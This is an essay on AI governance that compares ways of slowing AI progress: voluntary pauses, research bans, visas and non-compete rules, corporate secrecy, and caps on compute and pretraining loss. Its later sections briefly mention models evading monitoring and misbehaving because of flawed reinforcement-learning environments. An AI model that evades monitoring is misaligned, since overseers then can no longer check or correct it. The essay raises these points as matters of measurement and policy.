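### What made the Asilomar pause possible

Biologists had more success with a voluntary pause in the 1970s. They had just learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared creating bacteria that could spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments, and no one is known to have broken the pause. About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California the following February. They agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter containment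 for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous kinds. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976.

Few people could do these experiments, and they were easy to find, because the method was new and needed scarce materials. Public agencies paid for most of their work and could withdraw the money. The pause covered only certain experiments, so a biologist who complied could keep working on something else. It also didn't have to last long, because the scientists wanted time to write safety rules and seven months was enough to agree on the outline.

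AI developers could copy some of this. Pausing for a few months, with a stated condition for resuming, is a much smaller sacrifice for researchers than giving up their careers. Replacing them would also be less of a problem, because a company could hardly train new experts before the pause ended. But the financial incentives are different. Berg's colleagues were mostly academics, and Genentech, the first major genetic engineering company, didn't exist until 1976. Berg wrote in 2008 that once scientists from corporations dominate a field, it is too late for this kind of agreement. That may be too pessimistic, since companies can also make agreements, but a researcher's promise to pause will have little effect if their employer has promised investors to continue the work.

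### Banning research by law

A government that doesn't trust voluntary restraint could forbid the research. In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations, about a hundredth of a large 2026 run, and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. It would also ban research that makes AI algorithms more efficient. Forethought notes that the MIRI researchers admit such a ban is "controversial and normally a bad idea" but think it is necessary, because they expect the compute needed for a given ability to fall by a factor of three every year.

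Forethought concludes from its work on scale-dependent algorithms that limits on research are less necessary if governments cap training compute. Most past improvements helped much more because compute kept growing. Forethought estimates the total gain from 2017 to 2025 at about 21,400× with the actual growth in compute, but only 155× with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. The doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13. Almost all of the 155× comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, which was a one-time change.

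The rate of algorithmic progress determines how long a compute cap remains useful. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, it will fit under the treaty's cap once the compute it needs falls a hundredfold.

| Assumed fall in compute for a given ability | Time until it fits under the cap |
|---|---|
| By half every 13 months (Forethought, fixed compute) | 7.2 years |
| Threefold a year (the draft treaty) | 4.2 years |
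| 16-fold a year (lower MIRI estimate of catch-up) | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold a year (higher MIRI estimate of catch-up) | 1.1 years |

Forethought's rate measures pretraining loss, while a regulator cares about abilities, which also come from post-training. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning probably works much better at larger scale too, but says there is no conclusive evidence. The catch-up rates cover abilities, but they come from years when developers of small models could learn from large models that kept improving. Under the treaty the large models would stop improving, although developers could still train small models on text from existing ones. The true figure could easily fall between the second and third rows, in which case other measures would have to supplement the cap within a few years.

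Forethought also concludes that limits on research are less effective if compute keeps growing. The plan *AI 2040*, for example, would slow algorithmic progress but let the largest training runs grow about 4.6-fold a year, from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² in 2035. If a new method's advantage grew with scale as fast as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, that advantage would be nearly 100 times larger by 2035. Even a poor implementation would then show a clear advantage. Larger runs could also make new kinds of improvement possible.

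This is a strong objection to letting compute grow while hoping that nobody notices better algorithms. It is weaker if a government controls who can use the largest computers, because Forethought's argument depends partly on more and more researchers getting enough compute to explore. If only a few monitored projects can run experiments above 10²⁸ operations, inspectors can read their plans and block some tests. Someone might still think of a better algorithm, but it would be harder to learn how well it worked.

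Any ban on a topic also requires the government to predict where the next improvement will come from. A regulator listing dangerous AI topics in 2016 would have had little reason to include machine translation, the problem the Transformer's inventors were working on. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and later helped make ChatGPT useful and popular. A narrow ban will miss work like this, and a ban broad enough to cover it will also stop much of the research that might make AI safer.

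American law would also have to change. Export controls restrict sharing some technologies with foreigners, but they generally exempt published research. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret from the moment someone has the idea. Congress could try to do the same for AI algorithms, but far more people work on them, and courts might rule that such a law violates freedom of speech.

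### The best case for limiting research

A cap on training compute doesn't stop people from finding better methods. Larsen and colleagues want any cap on the frontier to include some limit on algorithmic progress, because someone could steal unused discoveries or apply them all at once.

Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that almost every way of slowing AI creates some kind of backlog. If companies move chips from research to other uses, they can move them back. If they delay the release of strong models, those models accumulate. Larsen and colleagues argue that a delay is still worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. That standard is reasonable, but whether a delay meets it depends on what people do with the time. Unused algorithms are also harder to deal with than unused chips, since inspectors can count and seal chips, but researchers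 will still know the algorithms.

Much of the research could also continue without breaking the treaty's hardware rules. Eight H100 chips would have been enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and the treaty would monitor only clusters of more than 16.

An incomplete ban on research could still be useful. Suppose it drove away a random nine tenths of researchers but left experiment compute unchanged. In the formula with equal weights, the pace of progress would fall to 32 percent at an elasticity of 1 and to 18 percent at 0.5. The hundredfold fall that takes 4.2 years in the table would take about 13 or 23 years, respectively. If the ban also removed nine tenths of experiment compute, it would take 42 years. These figures don't depend on identifying the best researchers in advance, and replacing those who left would be illegal. AI agents could do some of the forbidden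 work, but running many of them requires chips, which are easier to find than a person working on paper.

A long ban might also cause researchers to lose skills. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on interviews with nuclear weapons designers in the United States. The designers relied on judgement learned from colleagues and from tests, such as knowing when to distrust a computer simulation, and they couldn't put all of it in a manual. The paper argues that if everyone stopped designing weapons and trained no successors, this knowledge would fade, and the weapons would become, to some extent, "uninvented".

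Their best evidence is how long countries took to copy a bomb they knew was possible. The Manhattan Project took about three years. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies, but its full-scale project still took four years, from 1945 to 1949. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but took more than five years to build a bomb after deciding to do so in 1947. These countries also had fewer resources and had to produce their own nuclear material, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only cause of the delays.

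The Livermore laboratory's Nth Country Experiment suggests that newcomers can do a lot without practical skill in a field. In the 1960s, the laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb using only public information. They produced a credible design in less than three years. But they didn't have to build the bomb, which would have required much of the practical skill.

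AI skills would probably fade more slowly than weapons skills. Training code contains much of its inventors' knowledge, and anyone with a copy can run it. Newcomers can learn from thousands of cheap experiments, and AI models can read and explain old experiment logs. The skill of managing a huge training run might still be lost, since few people have it and they learn it only by doing it. But losing it would take years and require nearly every company to stop such runs, because when one researcher resigns, the others continue to practise.

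### Attracting researchers and keeping them

Policies that aim for a lead can succeed where policies to slow the field would fail. A country that recruits a rival's researchers gains if it uses them well and the rival can't replace them quickly, even if progress worldwide isn't delayed.

AI research in the United States has gained a lot from immigration. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted in 2022. Of those who worked in the United States, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Six of the Transformer's eight inventors were born abroad. Hardly anyone outside their field knew of most of them before 2017, so a programme that admitted only famous researchers could have missed them.

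American visa rules favour established stars over researchers who are not yet well known. The O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no annual limit. The H-1B visa, the main route for other skilled workers, is limited to 85,000 a year for most employers. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new H-1B petitions for workers abroad, initially for one year. The payment is a greater burden for a start-up hiring an unknown graduate than for a company offering a researcher millions. From 2026, the H-1B lottery also favours jobs with higher wages. China, by contrast, introduced the K visa in October 2025, which lets young science and technology graduates apply without an employer.

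Companies can also try to keep researchers from joining competitors. A non-compete term forbids an employee to work for a rival for some time after leaving. The rules on these terms vary widely.

| Place | Rule on non-compete terms |
|---|---|
| United States, federal | No general ban. A court struck down the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025 |
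| California | Void for almost all employees, even if they signed elsewhere |
| Florida | Up to four years for some highly paid employees, under a 2025 law |
| United Kingdom | Enforceable if a court finds them reasonable |
| China | Up to two years for senior and technical staff, and the employer must pay compensation |

OpenAI and Anthropic are both in California, so they can't use these terms to keep most of their staff. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing researchers not to work for competitors for up to a year.

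A year can be enough to make a researcher's private knowledge obsolete. Suppose a company's methods improve threefold a year and its rival is six months behind, a gap of about 1.7 times. A recruit who starts immediately can help the rival catch up. If the recruit has to wait a year, the rival will by then have moved six months past what the recruit knows. The researcher's judgement keeps its value for longer. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on non-compete terms had helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston by letting knowledge spread between employers. If so, wider use of these terms would protect individual leading companies but slow the field, and a government that wants both a national lead and a fast industry would have to choose between them.

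China has gone further by restricting travel. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States unless the trip was urgent. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, say whom they had met. Other reports said that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta. Many of these restrictions seem to come from private instructions rather than a published rule for AI researchers, so it is hard to say how many people they affect.

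These restrictions may stop a few valuable people from emigrating, and they make it harder for foreign companies to recruit researchers at conferences. But they also cut researchers off from colleagues abroad, and such isolation did great damage to science during the First World War. The damage is smaller today because papers and open models still cross borders when researchers can't. China also has many potential replacements for researchers who leave. A Hoover Institution study found that more than half of about 200 DeepSeek researchers had never studied or worked abroad. An American attempt to weaken DeepSeek by recruiting Chinese graduates of American universities would therefore miss most of these researchers.

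Holding a researcher back can fail even when officials choose the right person. Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. American officials kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his secret knowledge would go out of date, and then let him go to China, where he led the development of the missile programme. China was building an industry almost from nothing, so his general skill and ability to train others mattered more than the latest secrets. His absence did no obvious harm to the American programme, where many others could do similar work.

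### Secrecy between AI companies

AI companies now protect their methods mainly by not publishing them. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could still say that text had been redacted and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

Such secrecy can apply to every result, so no one has to guess which researcher matters most. It works against rivals who could otherwise copy a method within weeks. But people who know the method can still change jobs, and California's ban on non-compete agreements makes this easy. Trade secret law forbids them to take documents or disclose specific secrets to a new employer, but they will still know which experiments would be a waste of time.

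The public and other outsiders can't judge how fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic without evidence that might also help its competitors. OpenAI accepted some of that risk when it published its loss curve. Pachocki admitted that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent. The figures reveal very little about how to achieve a lower loss, so companies can probably share measurements much more safely than methods.

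### Limits on compute

Policies that cap chips or models don't require a forecast of who will make the next discovery or where. A cap on training compute applies equally to a leading researcher and an unknown graduate. But it still depends on a forecast of the overall rate of progress.

Existing laws use training compute thresholds to trigger reporting and safety duties, not to cap compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's training compute set off a debate among policy specialists. Even a cap at 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

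Regulators also have to decide which operations to count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the European law was drafted. Companies now also spend a lot on reinforcement learning, synthetic data, and training large models to teach smaller ones. A rule that counts only the final model's training can miss much of this.

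Another approach is to limit all the compute a company uses to improve AI, including compute for experiments. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which activities would count toward such a limit. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but they want companies to remain free to spend compute on safety and on giving outsiders access to models. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

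They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. This is questionable, because nine of Barnett's 36 innovations needed almost no compute. However, companies usually have to test a promising method at larger scale before risking it in an expensive model, and the limit would apply to those tests. Small experiments would continue to produce ideas, but companies would adopt fewer of them. Untested ideas would accumulate, so the limit would reduce the backlog but not prevent it.

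### Limits on perplexity

Pachocki's proposal would limit the loss that models reach in pretraining instead of the resources used to train them. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for example by finding a successor to today's methods of reading a model's chain of reasoning. They would then set another limit. Unlike a compute cap, this limit wouldn't weaken as pretraining methods improved. For this reason, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers a limit based on perplexity to one based on compute alone.

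Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki did not say what the first limit would be or when it would start. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about eleven weeks on METR's steep trend, or in less than seven months on the slower average trend. Developers would have to agree quickly to stop before that range.

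They would also need a common scale. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for, and measuring loss per character on the same text would remove most of the problem. Stopping a company from deliberately making its loss look worse is harder. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter. An auditor would easily catch this trick, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual tokeniser or training objective had an honest purpose.

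Anthropic mainly objects that a limit on loss ignores reinforcement learning. As 凤凰网 explains, such a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Loss is also a poor guide to the ability of Anthropic's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of ability. Kaplan thinks a given loss suggests a minimum level of ability but not a maximum.

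Kaplan also thinks that reinforcement learning may be riskier for alignment, so he doesn't want a limit to push developers towards it. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents of model misbehavior. Lorica adds that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

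These objections are convincing against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, but they would still welcome the limit as a first step. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks any limit on finished models lets algorithmic progress accumulate, and he prefers caps on the compute that companies use for research.

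Kaplan supports sharing loss data but would add three measurements: a model's ability once all its training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last would cover algorithmic progress directly, whoever or whatever produced it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes related figures on how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company to check these figures. Amodei has suggested that companies wait a fixed number of days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. This rule would be simple to state, but a company would have to open its internal records to prove it had complied.

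Every version of these limits needs outsiders who can read a company's training code and recognise a trick. Few people have that skill, and AI companies pay them far more than a regulator can. So even a government that avoids relying on a few inventors may depend on hiring some of their colleagues to enforce the limits.
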